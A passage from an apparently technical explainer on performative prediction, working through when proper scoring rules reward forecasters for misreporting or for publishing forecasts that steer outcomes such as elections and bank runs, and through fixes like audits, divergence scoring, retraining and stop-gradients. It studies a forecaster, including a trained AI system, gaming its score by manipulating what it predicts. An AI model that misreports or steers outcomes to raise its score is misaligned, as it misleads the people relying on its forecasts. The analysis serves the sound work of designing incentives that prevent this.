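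At that limit the trader owns 1,200 tickets, of which 1,000 cover the debt. The remaining 200 are a bet on the candidate. A trader who could not influence the election and believed the chance was 60% would have no reason to buy more, because the next ticket would cost more than it was worth.

Now suppose that other people watch the trader's limit and respond to it as voters respond to the forecast. Raising the limit to 61 cents means buying 20 more tickets at an average price of 60.5 cents. Each is worth only 60.25 cents, so the trader loses 5 cents on them. But the higher limit also raises the value of the other 200 tickets by a quarter of a cent each, a gain of 50 cents. Knowingly overpaying for the 20 tickets therefore leaves the trader 45 cents ahead.

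This goes on until the limit reaches 65 cents. By then the overpayment on each new ticket is 3.75 cents, and the loss on the new tickets cancels the gain on the old ones. In the general formula, G″(p) corresponds to the number of tickets on offer at each price. If there are many, pushing the price up is expensive, so the best report stays closer to the resulting chance.

Honesty can still pay best if a correct forecast leaves the forecaster with no stake in the outcome and the forecaster's influence is not too strong. With no stake, the payment for that forecast is the same whether or not the event happens, so making the event more or less likely doesn't raise the expected payment for it. Under the Brier rule, this happens at 50%. If the election were f(p) = 0.375 + 0.25p, the fixed point would be 50% and would also be the best report.

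A payer could create the same situation in the original election, and make 60% the best report, by charging the forecaster an extra €200 if the candidate wins. The rule would still be strictly proper, because the charge depends only on the result and so would not distort a forecast that had no influence. But to set the charge, the payer would already have to know the fixed point, and would then have little need for the forecaster.

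All this assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score, knows f and takes it into account when choosing a forecast. A procedure that adjusts the forecast while treating the outcome probabilities as fixed does not create the same incentive.

### How common is the problem?

Oesterheld and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that the forecast with the best expected score is a fixed point. For any such rule and any p* strictly between 0% and 100%, there is a response function whose only fixed point is p*, but for which another forecast has a better expected score. This function's influence bound L is below 1, so changing the forecast always changes the outcome's probability by a smaller amount.

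The proof starts from an extreme case in which every forecast comes true, f(p) = p. All forecasts are then fixed points, and a forecast p earns G(p). Because G is strictly convex, it can't have its highest value at p*, which lies between the two ends. So some forecast p′ earns more than p*. Next, one changes the response function slightly, to

f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp*,

where α is a small positive number. Now p* is the only fixed point. The forecast p′ is no longer correct, but the chance that results from it has moved only a little, and so has its expected score. If α is small enough, p′ still does better than p*.

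Under the Brier penalty, if p* = 0.6, p′ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, a forecast of 90% makes the event 87% likely and has an expected penalty of 0.114. The correct forecast of 60% has an expected penalty of 0.24, more than twice as much.

A payer who doesn't know f therefore can't rely on strict propriety to obtain a correct forecast. But a rule that fails for one response function can work for another. The proof uses a world in which forecasts very nearly come true by themselves, and the result can change when outcomes respond less strongly to the forecast. With a Brier penalty and a linear response function whose fixed point is 50%, the correct forecast has the lowest expected penalty if the slope is below one half and the highest if it is above.

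The problem in Proposition 1 could still be rare. Theorem 2 addresses this by drawing the response function at random. If the random functions are smooth enough and the scoring rule is twice differentiable, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% maximizes the forecaster's score. The theorem also holds for more than two outcomes.

The reason is visible in the condition for a best report. At a fixed point, p − f(p) is zero, so f′(p)G′(p) must be zero as well. This can happen in two ways:

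- The stake G′(p) is zero. Since G is strictly convex, there is at most one such forecast, and the fixed point would have to fall exactly on it.
- The influence f′(p) is zero. The graph of f would have to be level at the very point where it meets the diagonal.

Either would be a coincidence, because under the technical assumptions f(p) and its slope vary randomly enough that each exact combination of the two has probability zero. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian process, a standard way of drawing smooth random curves, restricted to curves that stay between 0 and 1.

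These assumptions exclude events like rain, which the forecast can't influence. In such cases f is flat everywhere, and honesty is always best. The assumptions also exclude a forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that f is flat, because they don't allow a flat function to have positive probability. So the theorem applies to forecasters who definitely have some influence, of a kind that no one has arranged to suit the scoring rule. It is convincing for them, but any departure from the fixed point counts as a failure, however small, so the theorem doesn't show how large the error is.

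The restriction to forecasts strictly between 0% and 100% also matters. For the bank whose depositors all withdraw once the forecast passes 50%, the two correct forecasts are 0% and 100%. Both have a penalty of zero, the lowest possible, so paying for accuracy does lead to a fixed point in this case.

When there is no fixed point, one report still scores best under the rule. In the epidemic example, the Brier penalty is lowest, at 0.25, for a forecast of exactly 50%, the highest that does not trigger social distancing. The forecaster would publish 50% knowing that the wave was coming, because a forecast of 51% would prevent the wave and receive a slightly higher penalty.

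Boeken and colleagues prove a related impossibility result, also for forecasts that say what will happen under each possible reaction. They imagine a public that makes the outcome hard to predict after any correct forecast and easy to predict after certain false ones. If a false forecast of the easy outcome can earn more than a correct forecast of the hard one, the forecaster will choose the false one. This result excludes a broad class of payment rules, but its proof needs a public whose reactions make correct forecasts earn less. Proposition 1 doesn't need this assumption, because its response function is a straight line on which the outcome follows the forecast, though the proof may need it to follow very closely.

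### Which fixed point pays best?

Suppose a forecaster publishes only correct forecasts, on principle or because a publisher requires it. If there are several fixed points, the scoring rule can still influence which one they publish. A forecaster who publishes a fixed point p earns G(p), and because G is strictly convex, any fixed point that lies between two others earns less than at least one of them. The best-paid fixed point is therefore either the lowest or the highest.

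Oesterheld and colleagues show that with more than two outcomes, the fixed point that pays the forecaster most can't be a weighted average of other fixed points. In a three-candidate election, each forecast is a point in a triangle, so this rules out every fixed point inside a shape whose corners are other fixed points.

A rule is symmetric if it treats the two outcomes alike, so that G(p) = G(1 − p). The Brier penalty and the logarithmic score are both symmetric. Symmetric rules favor the fixed point furthest from 50%, which makes the event most predictable. For the bank with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, the expected Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A newspaper that wants a good score will avoid 60%, although that forecast is just as correct as the other two. It has no preference between 10% and 90%, however much the difference matters to the depositors.

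An asymmetric rule can break this tie either way. The simplest such rule adds a fixed bonus to the Brier reward whenever there is a run. With a bonus of 0.1, the expected reward is 0 for a correct forecast of 90% and −0.08 for a correct forecast of 10%. With a bonus of 1, G(p) becomes p², which increases with p, so the highest fixed point always has the highest expected reward. If the bonus of 1 is instead given when there is no run, G(p) becomes (1 − p)², and the lowest fixed point has the highest expected reward.

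All these rules are strictly proper. If the newspaper had no influence on the outcome, the bonus would depend on luck and would not affect its forecasts. People may choose such rules for innocent reasons. Gneiting and Raftery mention Robert Winkler's argument that symmetric rules do not always reward forecasting skill appropriately, and that asymmetric ones are sometimes needed. This is a technical choice for weather forecasts, but if a newspaper's forecast can cause a bank run, an asymmetric rule can in effect pay the newspaper to cause it.

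No strictly proper rule pays equally well for all correct forecasts. G would have to be constant, and a constant function is not strictly convex. The tangents of a constant G are all the same level line, so the rule would pay the same for every forecast between 0% and 100%, right or wrong.

The differences in G also affect comparisons between forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to the same situations, because some places and seasons have more predictable weather than others. Meteorologists try to correct for this with "skill scores", which measure the improvement over a reference forecast such as the historical average. Skill scores are generally not proper, even for weather. The problem is worse when forecasts influence outcomes, because two newspapers can start with identical banks and create different situations. A newspaper that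 always published 60% would have a much higher average penalty than one that always published 90%, even though both were exactly right.

### The best report on the bank

The newspaper doesn't have to forecast a fixed point. Its response function is f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), and the newspaper can do better than 0.09 by forecasting either 0 or 1.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier penalty |
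|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The score-maximizing report is 100%. By publishing it, the newspaper predicts a certain run while knowing there is a 5.4% chance that none will happen. But the report also raises the chance of a run from 90% to 94.6%, and the expected penalty is two fifths lower than at either of the best fixed points.

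The tie between 10% and 90% has also disappeared. The best low forecast is now about 3%, with an expected penalty of 0.078. Predicting a run scores better because a very high forecast can bring depositors closer to a certain run than a very low forecast can bring them to certain calm. The Brier rule itself does not favor runs. By predicting a run, the newspaper lowers its expected penalty by 0.024 and raises the chance of a run from about 8% to about 95%.

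False certainty can be worthwhile here because the Brier penalty is never more than 1. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of 100% followed by no run receives an infinite penalty. There is a 5.4% chance of no run after that forecast, so the expected penalty is infinite too. For the logarithmic score, the general formula has G′(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) and G″(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)). As p approaches 1, the stake grows without limit, but the penalty for misreporting grows much faster.

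Under the logarithmic score, the best report on the bank, found numerically, is about 97.3%, which leads to a 93.7% chance of a run. The report is therefore 3.6 percentage points too high, compared with 5.4 under the Brier penalty. In the election, the two rules give nearly the same best report, about 64.6% under the logarithmic score and 65% under the Brier penalty.

The logarithmic score thus removes the false claim of certainty, but the newspaper still prefers a run. With natural logarithms, its expected penalty is about 0.25 for reporting 97.3%, about 0.30 for the best low forecast (about 5.5%), and about 0.33 for either of the correct forecasts, 10% and 90%.

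## How large is the error, and can a better scoring rule remove it?

In the election, a forecaster paid under the Brier rule publishes 65% when the resulting chance is 61.25%, an error of 3.75 percentage points. The error can be much larger or smaller, depending on how strongly the forecast moves the outcome and on the shape of the scoring rule.

### Limits on the error

At a best report between 0% and 100%, the reporting error is f′(p)G′(p)/G″(p): the forecaster's influence, times the stake in the outcome, divided by how fast that stake changes with the report. The influence can't exceed the bound L. Oesterheld and colleagues use this in their Theorem 3, which for a yes-or-no event limits the error of a score-maximizing report to

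|p − f(p)| ≤ L · |G′(p)| / G″(p).

The limit also applies to reports of exactly 0% or 100%. The forecaster can still move such a report towards the chance that results from it, and if the report is the best one, that move can't improve the score. With more than two outcomes, the theorem has the same form but uses the lengths of vectors instead of single numbers.

For the Brier rule, the right-hand side is L times the distance from p to 50%, which is at most L/2. The election has L = 0.25, so a forecaster there would misreport by at most 12.5 points. The actual error is 3.75 points, a quarter of the report's 15-point distance from 50%. A more one-sided race can reach the limit. If f(p) = 0.625 + 0.25p, the correct forecast is about 83%, but the report with the best expected score is 100%, which leads to a chance of 87.5%, 12.5 points below the report.

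Theorem 4 limits the distance to the fixed point p* when L is below 1. The report is some distance from f(p), and f(p) is at most L times |p − p*| from the fixed point, so

|p − p*| ≤ |p − f(p)| / (1 − L).

In the election this gives 3.75 / 0.75 = 5 points, exactly the gap between 65% and 60%.

With the logarithmic score, the error is at most 0.224L, less than half the Brier limit. For L = 0.25, that is 5.6 percentage points. This limit follows from the score's ratio of stake to sensitivity, which is p(1 − p) times the log odds of p and is largest when p is about 82%.

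An error that is small in percentage points can still be serious when the event is rare. If a disaster has f(p) = 0.0075 + 0.25p, the correct forecast is 1%. Under the logarithmic score, the best report is about 0.35%, and the resulting chance is 0.84%. The forecast is off by only half a percentage point, but it puts a 1 in 120 danger at 1 in 288. Under the Brier rule, the best report is 0%. Oesterheld and colleagues also found that, under the logarithmic score, errors measured in log odds stay large even for fixed points close to 0% or 100%.

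As L approaches 1, the limit in Theorem 4 becomes useless, and no other rule would help. For any strictly proper rule, there are response functions with L just below 1 for which the best report is almost 100 points from the only fixed point. Suppose f rises from 2.4% at a forecast of 0% to 80% at a forecast of 80%, and stays at 80% for higher forecasts. The only correct forecast is 80%, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.16. Reporting 0% has an expected penalty of 0.024, because the resulting chance is only 2.4%. That report is 80 points from the fixed point, but a reader relying on the forecast cares about its distance from the resulting chance, which is 2.4 points.

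### Simulated forecasters

Oesterheld and colleagues tested how close the errors of optimal reports come to these limits. They computed the best reports under the Brier rule for yes-or-no events with linear response functions, varying the slope from 0 to 1 and the fixed point from 0% to 100%, and recorded the largest error for each slope. Up to a slope of 0.5, the largest error equals the theoretical limit. The same holds for the logarithmic score.

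Above a slope of 0.5, the error under the Brier rule shrinks again. The best report is then always 0% or 100%, so the forecaster can't exaggerate any further, while a steeper f brings the outcome closer to the report. The largest possible error for these slopes is (1 − α)/2, where α is the slope. For linear response functions, the error is therefore largest at a slope of 0.5, where it can reach 25 points. At a slope of 1, every forecast comes true, so there is no error.

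A second simulation used five outcomes. Here f multiplies the forecast by a 5 × 5 matrix. Each column gives the outcome probabilities that would follow if the forecaster declared a particular outcome certain. The researchers drew each column at random, with all probability distributions equally likely. They generated 1,000 functions and abandoned 52 whose computation took longer than two minutes, leaving 948.

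| Distance from the best report | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to the resulting probabilities | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 | 0.100 |
| to the fixed point | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 | 0.152 |

These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. Moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of 0.100, and moving about eleven gives 0.152. A typical error was large enough to matter for many decisions. The general limit of 0.894L was on average 0.404 higher than the actual error. The limit that uses the distance between the report and an even forecast of 20% for each outcome was much closer, on average 0.064 higher, but nobody can calculate it until the forecaster has reported.

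The position of the fixed point mattered at least as much as the forecaster's influence. The error correlated with the fixed point's distance from the even forecast (0.41) and with L (0.31). Forecasters can gain the most by exaggerating when the correct forecast already leans towards some outcomes.

The average error of 0.100 was measured on random matrices, in which L averaged about 0.56. Whether it applies to newspapers or pollsters depends on how steep their response functions are.

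### How far do published forecasts move people?

Elections are the best-studied case. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) had 1,171 people play a voting game over five rounds. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting cost $1, and players were told it raised their team's chance of winning. Each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a projected vote share and a probability of winning, both chosen at random.

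Players voted less often as the forecast probability moved away from 50%. A forecast 20 points away lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9. The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

These figures measure changes in turnout, while the slope of f measures a change in the chance of winning, so converting one to the other takes several assumptions. Suppose two candidates have the same number of supporters, 60% of whom would vote, and the final vote share has a standard error of two points. Suppose also that the forecast for one candidate rises from 50% to 70%.

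- If only the favorite's supporters see it and their turnout falls by 3.4 points, the favorite's vote share drops to 48.5% and the chance of winning to about 23%. The slope of f is about −1.3.
- If only a tenth of the favorite's supporters see it, the chance drops to about 47%, and the slope is about −0.14.
- If both sides react equally, the vote shares stay the same and the slope is zero.

The experiment does not show which of these cases holds. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on which side was ahead, and this favors a slope near zero. They suspect that real elections are less balanced, because the American outlets that published such forecasts in 2016 had mostly left-leaning audiences. In a separate survey of 4,151 people, probabilities also raised respondents' certainty about the winner more when their own candidate was ahead.

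The Brier error is at most seven percentage points if the slope is −0.14, and at most about 1.4 points for a report near 60%. If the slope is −1.3, the limit is too loose to be much use.

The slope is steep in the first case because the race is close. Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, points out that a candidate forecast to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points, already has an 84% chance of winning. In a race that close, a one-point change in the vote can change the chance of winning by up to 20 points, whereas in a landslide it has almost no effect.

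Gelman was reviewing a dispute about whether forecasts depress turnout. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen had also found that people draw more extreme conclusions from probabilities than from vote shares, but they found no significant effect on voting intentions, even after pooling four studies with 854 participants. Westwood and colleagues replied that intentions are a poor measure. In their survey, 93% said they would vote, which left little room for differences, and an effect appeared only when voting cost money. Gelman thought the null result was too noisy to be informative, but he was also skeptical that small interventions have large effects. He concluded that he did not know whether forecasts could swing an election.

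A more realistic study, *Swaying the Public?* by Yang, Cai and colleagues, suggests the opposite. They built a working forecast of 33 races for governor in the 2022 midterms and showed it to 1,327 people in 15 states. The forecast slightly increased people's intentions to take part in the elections, but the study did not test whether they voted.

An accident in 2018 came closer to the ideal experiment, in which someone changes the forecast and nothing else. On election night, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts, and its live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the party's odds on a betting market also rose above 50%, and that yields on US government bonds rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Published forecasts can therefore change beliefs and prices within minutes.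 For votes, even the sign of the slope remains uncertain, so a payer who wants an honest election forecast can't count on L being small.

### A rule with almost no error

A payer who can't reduce the forecaster's influence can still make the error small by choosing a G for which the ratio G′/G″ is small everywhere. If G(p) = exp(Kp), then G′ is K times G and G″ is K² times G, so the ratio is 1/K for every report. The error of a best report between 0% and 100% is then the slope of f divided by K.

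With K = 100 and a slope of 0.25, the error is 0.0025, or a quarter of a percentage point. In the election, the forecaster would publish 60.33%, and the actual chance would then be 60.08%. If the payer knows only that the slope never exceeds L, setting K = L/ε keeps the error within ε. Oesterheld and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that such a rule exists for every L and every ε > 0 when there are only two outcomes. If L is below 1, the payer can also choose K so that the report is within ε of the fixed point.

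The forecaster still has a stake in the outcome under this rule, and that stake is very large for high forecasts. But the penalty for misreporting grows just as fast, so it is never worth exaggerating by more than a tiny amount.

This growth makes the rule impractical. The penalty for a given misreport is proportional to exp(Kp). With K = 100, it is about 17 million times (exp(100/6)) as large when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. If a one-point error costs the forecaster one cent near 50%, it costs about €173,000 near 67%. No one could pay a human expert this way. Oesterheld and colleagues add that an AI model trained with the rule might learn to predict well near two thirds and badly near one half, because errors near one half would barely affect its score.

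Another formula would not avoid the problem. To keep the error below ε, the ratio G′/G″ must stay at or below roughly ε/L. That forces the stake G′ to multiply by a constant factor over every short stretch of probabilities, which is exponential growth. Theorem 6 makes this precise. It compares the cost of overstating the chance by 4ε/(L + 1) at different true chances between a and b. For any proper rule that keeps the error below ε, the highest such cost is at least

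L/(2L + 6) · [3(L + 1)/(L + 3)]^((L + 1)(b − a)/(8ε) − 5/2)

times the lowest. The range from a to b can stay well away from 0% and 100%, so the defect is not confined to extreme forecasts.

The formula's minimum is much lower than the factor the exponential rule produces. For L = 0.25, true chances between 25% and 75%, and an allowed error of a quarter of a point, the penalties need to differ by a factor of only 2.4. For an allowed error of a tenth of a point, the factor is about 1,900. So a milder rule than the exponential one may exist for modest accuracy, but the factor must still grow exponentially as the allowed error shrinks.

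The exponential rule is also asymmetric. In the bank example, it rewards the highest fixed point, 90%, far more than any other, while its mirror image, G(p) = exp(K(1 − p)), rewards the lowest the most.

### Why three outcomes are harder

With three outcomes, a forecaster can influence one candidate's chance by misstating the chances of the other two. Suppose A's supporters are more likely to vote when B looks like a stronger rival than C. A's chance is 60% plus a quarter of the forecast for B minus the forecast for C, and B and C share the rest equally. The only correct forecast is 60% for A and 20% each for B and C.

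| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best report under the Brier rule | 66.2% | 29.2% | 4.6% |
| Resulting chances | 66.2% | 16.9% | 16.9% |

The forecaster is exactly right about A but off by 12.3 points on both B and C. Exaggerating B's strength makes A more likely to win, and the forecaster's score gains more from the more predictable result than it loses from the false claim about B and C.

A payer could use a rule that punishes errors about B and C more severely, but in another election the misleading split might be between A and B. Theorem 7 shows that no proper rule handles every case. For a given L, there is some error that the payer must accept, whatever the rule.

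The proof treats G as a bowl above the triangle of possible forecasts. Each contour line of the bowl joins forecasts that would get the same expected score if they were correct. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function for which moving the forecast along a contour moves the outcome probabilities uphill, where the expected score is higher. The score lost by misreporting along the contour depends on how sharply the contour bends, and the loss is very small where the contour is nearly straight. A scoring rule that prevented large misreports would therefore need contours that bend sharply everywhere. But a closed curve that bends sharply all the way round must be tiny, and some contour has to go round the middle of the triangle, so part of that contour must be fairly straight.

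With only two outcomes, the possible forecasts form a line instead of a triangle, so a forecaster can change the chance of an event only by changing the forecast of that event. This is why the exponential rule works in this case.

The unavoidable error in the proof is only about 0.013L when L is small, measured as a straight-line distance. For L = 0.1, that equals moving less than a tenth of a percentage point of probability from one outcome to another. Theorem 7 rules out a perfect guarantee, but it leaves open whether some rule for three outcomes could keep the error low enough for most purposes.

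### Salaries and audits

Every rule so far pays according to one forecast and one outcome, but a payer may have other evidence. For example, if a financial institution has misreported an important figure, a court can demand its internal documents. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds such audits to the forecaster's incentives and assumes that the chance of being caught rises with the distance between the forecast and the true probability.

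One of Chan's two kinds of influence, called "drift", moves the probability part of the way towards the forecast. The election fits this model, with 60% as the true probability. Suppose the forecaster pays the Brier penalty and also expects to lose A times (p − 0.6)² through audits. Chan's formula then gives a best report of

p = 0.6 + 0.05/(2A + 1).

Without audits this is 65%. It falls to 61.7% for A = 1 and to about 60.5% for A = 5, but it never reaches 60%. This is because a small exaggeration from 60% adds less to the expected audit penalty than it gains by making the election more predictable. Chan proves that the same happens with every strictly proper rule, whatever the size of the audit penalty, unless the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

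Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a fixed salary instead of paying for accuracy, so the forecaster no longer earns more by making the election more predictable. If the audits stay the same, only the audit cost depends on the report, and honest reporting minimizes it.

This works only if the auditor knows the true probability, or is at least more likely to object the further a forecast is from it. Chan concedes that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one, and that it is unclear how to impose audit costs on an algorithm.

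The auditor also has to decide which probability counts as true. In Chan's other model, "reversion", confident forecasts push the race back towards 50%, for example when supporters of a sure winner stay at home. If the underlying probability is 80%, publishing 80% lowers the actual chance to 69.2%. An auditor who used the underlying probability would approve that forecast, although it is almost eleven points too high. The same auditor might penalize a forecaster who published the fixed point, which is about 73.4%.

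### Paying only for the reporting error

Boeken and colleagues propose comparing the forecast p with q, the event's probability once the forecast has influenced it. If the payer subtracts an estimate of the uncertainty term q(1 − q) from the Brier penalty, only the squared reporting error, (p − q)², remains on average. The general name for this remainder is "divergence", so the method can be called divergence scoring.

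A single outcome is not enough to estimate it. An outcome is either 1 or 0, so the expected value of any penalty based on one outcome changes along a straight line as q changes, and (p − q)² is a curve. Two independent outcomes are sufficient. Suppose a forecaster publishes the same forecast p in n separate cases with the same response function, and the event happens in a share m of them. Boeken and colleagues' estimate of the squared error is

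(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The first part compares the forecast with the observed frequency. The second corrects for chance variation in that frequency, so the estimate is right on average whenever n is at least 2.

Suppose two districts have independent results, and each responds to forecasts the way the election does. The forecaster publishes either 60% for both or 65% for both.

| Districts the candidate wins | Penalty for 60% | Probability | Penalty for 65% | Probability |
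|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.16 | 36% | 0.1225 | 37.5% |
| one | −0.24 | 48% | −0.2275 | 47.5% |
| neither | 0.36 | 16% | 0.4225 | 15.0% |
| Expected penalty | 0 | | 0.0014 | |

The forecast of 65% produces a 61.25% chance in each district, so the error is 3.75 percentage points, or 0.0375, and its square is about 0.0014. The forecast of 60% now has the lower expected penalty, whereas 65% did under the ordinary Brier rule. The payer did not need to know the response function.

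Individual penalties can be negative, in which case the forecaster receives a reward. If the candidate wins six of ten districts, for example, a report of 65% has an estimated squared error of 0.0025 − 0.0267, or about −0.024. The true squared error can't be negative, but the estimate is very uncertain, and its negative values offset others that are too high.

Boeken and colleagues note that the uncertainty does not affect the incentive, since a forecaster who maximizes the expected payment does best by being correct, even with two cases. They confirmed in simulations with 2 to 46 outcomes that the estimate is right on average. But forecasters who dislike risk may not accept such an uncertain payment, and a payer who wants to check afterwards whether a forecast was correct needs far more data. For a correct forecast of 60%, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.24 with two cases and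 about 0.036 with ten. It falls to 0.0014, the expected penalty for publishing 65%, only with about 240 cases. If people can react to a forecast in several ways and the forecaster makes a separate prediction for each, the payer needs at least two cases of every reaction.

The cases must also be independent, and elections in neighboring districts rarely are, because a national swing affects them all. With two districts, the expected penalty is the squared error plus the covariance of the two results. If the districts always vote the same way, the covariance is q(1 − q), and the scheme becomes the ordinary Brier rule. A weak correlation does less harm, and at 0.1 the best report in the election is about 60.4%. The scheme can't be used for a presidential election that happens once, because there is no second case.

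When the payer has enough independent cases, divergence scoring removes the preference for some fixed points over others. At the bank, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all have an expected penalty of zero, so the newspaper no longer earns more by avoiding 60% or by declaring a run certain. But it also loses nothing by publishing 90% when it could have published 10%. The incentive to be exact is weak too. Forecasts between 10% and 100% miss the resulting chance of a run by at most 5.4 points, so their expected penalty is at most 0.003.

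## Which learning procedures and markets settle on a fixed point?

Divergence scoring needs several independent cases that respond to forecasts in the same way. Another approach keeps an ordinary scoring rule and changes how the forecaster uses it. Forecasters misreport because they consider a forecast's effect on the outcome when choosing what to report. If they instead choose the forecast that scores best against the outcome's current probability, they gain nothing by making the outcome easier to predict. Several methods of training AI systems work this way, and a market with many small traders comes close.

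### Learning without steering

A forecaster can improve a score by fitting the forecast to current conditions, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call "learning", or by making the conditions easier to predict, which they call "steering". In the election, where f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p, moving the forecast from the correct 60% to 65% lowers the expected Brier penalty only through steering. If the candidate's chance stayed at 60%, the move would raise the penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425, so a forecaster who ignores steering stays at 60%.

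"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls a prediction p* performatively stable if no other prediction would score better against f(p*), the outcome distribution that p* produces. That is, p* maximizes S(p, f(p*)) over all p, with f(p*) held fixed. The score-maximizing report instead maximizes S(p, f(p)), where the outcome distribution changes with p.

Under a strictly proper rule, stable predictions are exactly the fixed points. The proof takes two lines:

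1. For any constant chance q, the only report with the best expected score is q itself.
2. Setting q = f(p*), the prediction p* is therefore the best report exactly when p* = f(p*).

This assumes that the forecaster can report any probability, but a machine-learning model may be less flexible. Suppose a model has to give the same forecast for two equally common kinds of election, and when it forecasts 60%, candidates win 50% of one kind and 70% of the other. The model is stable, because 60% is the best single forecast for the results it produces, but it is ten points off for both kinds.

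Stability is also easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, one can tell whether a prediction is stable using only the data that arrive after publishing it. Confirming that it has the best possible score would require knowing what every other prediction would have caused. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data people see there never contradict the prediction, even if a different one would have had a lower penalty.

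### A game with two players

Oesterheld and colleagues restate stability as a game. One player chooses the forecast p and receives S(p, q). The other chooses a probability q and receives S(q, f(p)), where f(p) is the true chance given the forecast. If the scoring rule S is strictly proper, the first player does best by choosing p = q, and the second by choosing q = f(p). The Nash equilibria, where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice, are therefore the fixed points, where p = f(p).

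In the election, both players choose 60%. If the forecaster chose 65% and the other player chose 61.25%, the forecaster could gain by switching to 61.25% while the other player's choice stayed the same.

The result depends on the players choosing at the same time. If the forecaster moves first, it knows the other player will respond with q = f(p), so its best choice is the p that maximizes S(p, f(p)), which is 65% in the election. That forecast is distorted, but the same payoffs lead to an accurate one when the forecaster treats q as given.

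Treutlein and Hudson, two of the researchers behind this work, suggest that both players could be parts of a single AI system, one making predictions and the other updating the system's beliefs. A system trained on historical records can't change those records, so a habit of steering outcomes would not improve its training score. It may learn only to match its predictions to its beliefs. If it later makes a public prediction and its beliefs correctly reflect the prediction's effect, it can settle only at a fixed point, which is much like what philosophers call a "ratifiable" choice. Training may not produce such a system, because systems with other habits could also perform well on historical data.

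### Repeated retraining

The simplest way to look for a stable prediction is to publish a forecast, observe the results, fit a new forecast to them and repeat. Researchers call this repeated retraining or repeated risk minimization. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the forecast that best fits the results of publishing p is f(p), so each round replaces p with f(p). In the election, a forecaster who starts at 50% moves to 57.5%, then to 59.4% and 59.8%.

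This is the method from Banach's theorem, but the forecaster doesn't need to know the response function in advance, because they can observe f(p) from the results. The sequence of forecasts is the same under the Brier penalty, the logarithmic score and even the impractical exponential rule, so the choice of scoring rule makes no difference.

For models with many adjustable parameters, the scoring rule matters again. Perdomo and others proved in 2020 that retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε is the most the data can move per unit change in the model, γ measures how sharply the penalty curves as the model changes, and β is the most the penalty's slope can change per unit change in the data. Sharp curvature helps because it keeps a small change in the data from moving the best model far. For a single probability under the Brier rule, γ and β are both 2, so the condition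 becomes L < 1.

Real results only approximate f(p), but small errors do not build up. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) proves a bound for several forecasters who retrain at the same time, and the bound also applies to a single forecaster. If perfect retraining multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most α < 1, and each round adds an error of at most η, the forecasts end up within η/(1 − α) of the equilibrium. In the election, α is 0.25, so errors of up to two percentage points per round leave the forecast within 2.7 points of the 60% equilibrium.

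If the response function is a straight line, the forecaster can stop after two rounds. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows how to calculate the fixed point from three consecutive predictions. In the election these are 50%, 57.5% and 59.375%. The forecast rises by 7.5 points and then by 1.875, so the slope is 1.875/7.5 = 0.25. The intercept is 0.575 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the fixed point is 0.45/(1 − 0.25) = 0.6, or 60%.

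The calculation works even when retraining does not converge. In the underdog race, where the forecasts swing from 52% to 48% and then to 56%, the ratio is −2 and the calculation gives the correct answer, 50⅔%. But it requires precise data. With 1,000 elections per round, the fixed point calculated for the first election would be off by about three percentage points due to chance, while a forecaster who published the frequency observed in the second round would typically be off by less than two.

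Using older data can help when retraining overshoots. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that averaging the last two training snapshots lets retraining converge even when the forecast's influence, as the paper measures it, exceeds the usual limit by about 15%. In an underdog race with a slope of −1.1, for example, plain retraining reverses the error's sign and makes it 10% larger each round. If the forecaster averages the last two results, overshoots in opposite directions partly cancel and the error shrinks toward zero.

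### Small steps with the outcome held constant

Most neural networks learn by gradient methods, which change a model slightly in whichever direction improves its score. The full slope of the expected score, G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p), includes the gain from steering as its second term. Programmers can remove this term with a "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat f(p) as a constant while the software calculates the slope. What remains is

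G″(p)(f(p) − p).

Since G″(p) is positive for the usual strictly proper rules, this expression always points from the forecast towards the resulting chance, and it is zero only at a fixed point. In the election example, the full slope of the Brier reward at 60% is 0.05, so ordinary gradient ascent keeps raising the forecast until it reaches 65%. With the stop-gradient, the slope at 60% is zero, so the forecast stays there.

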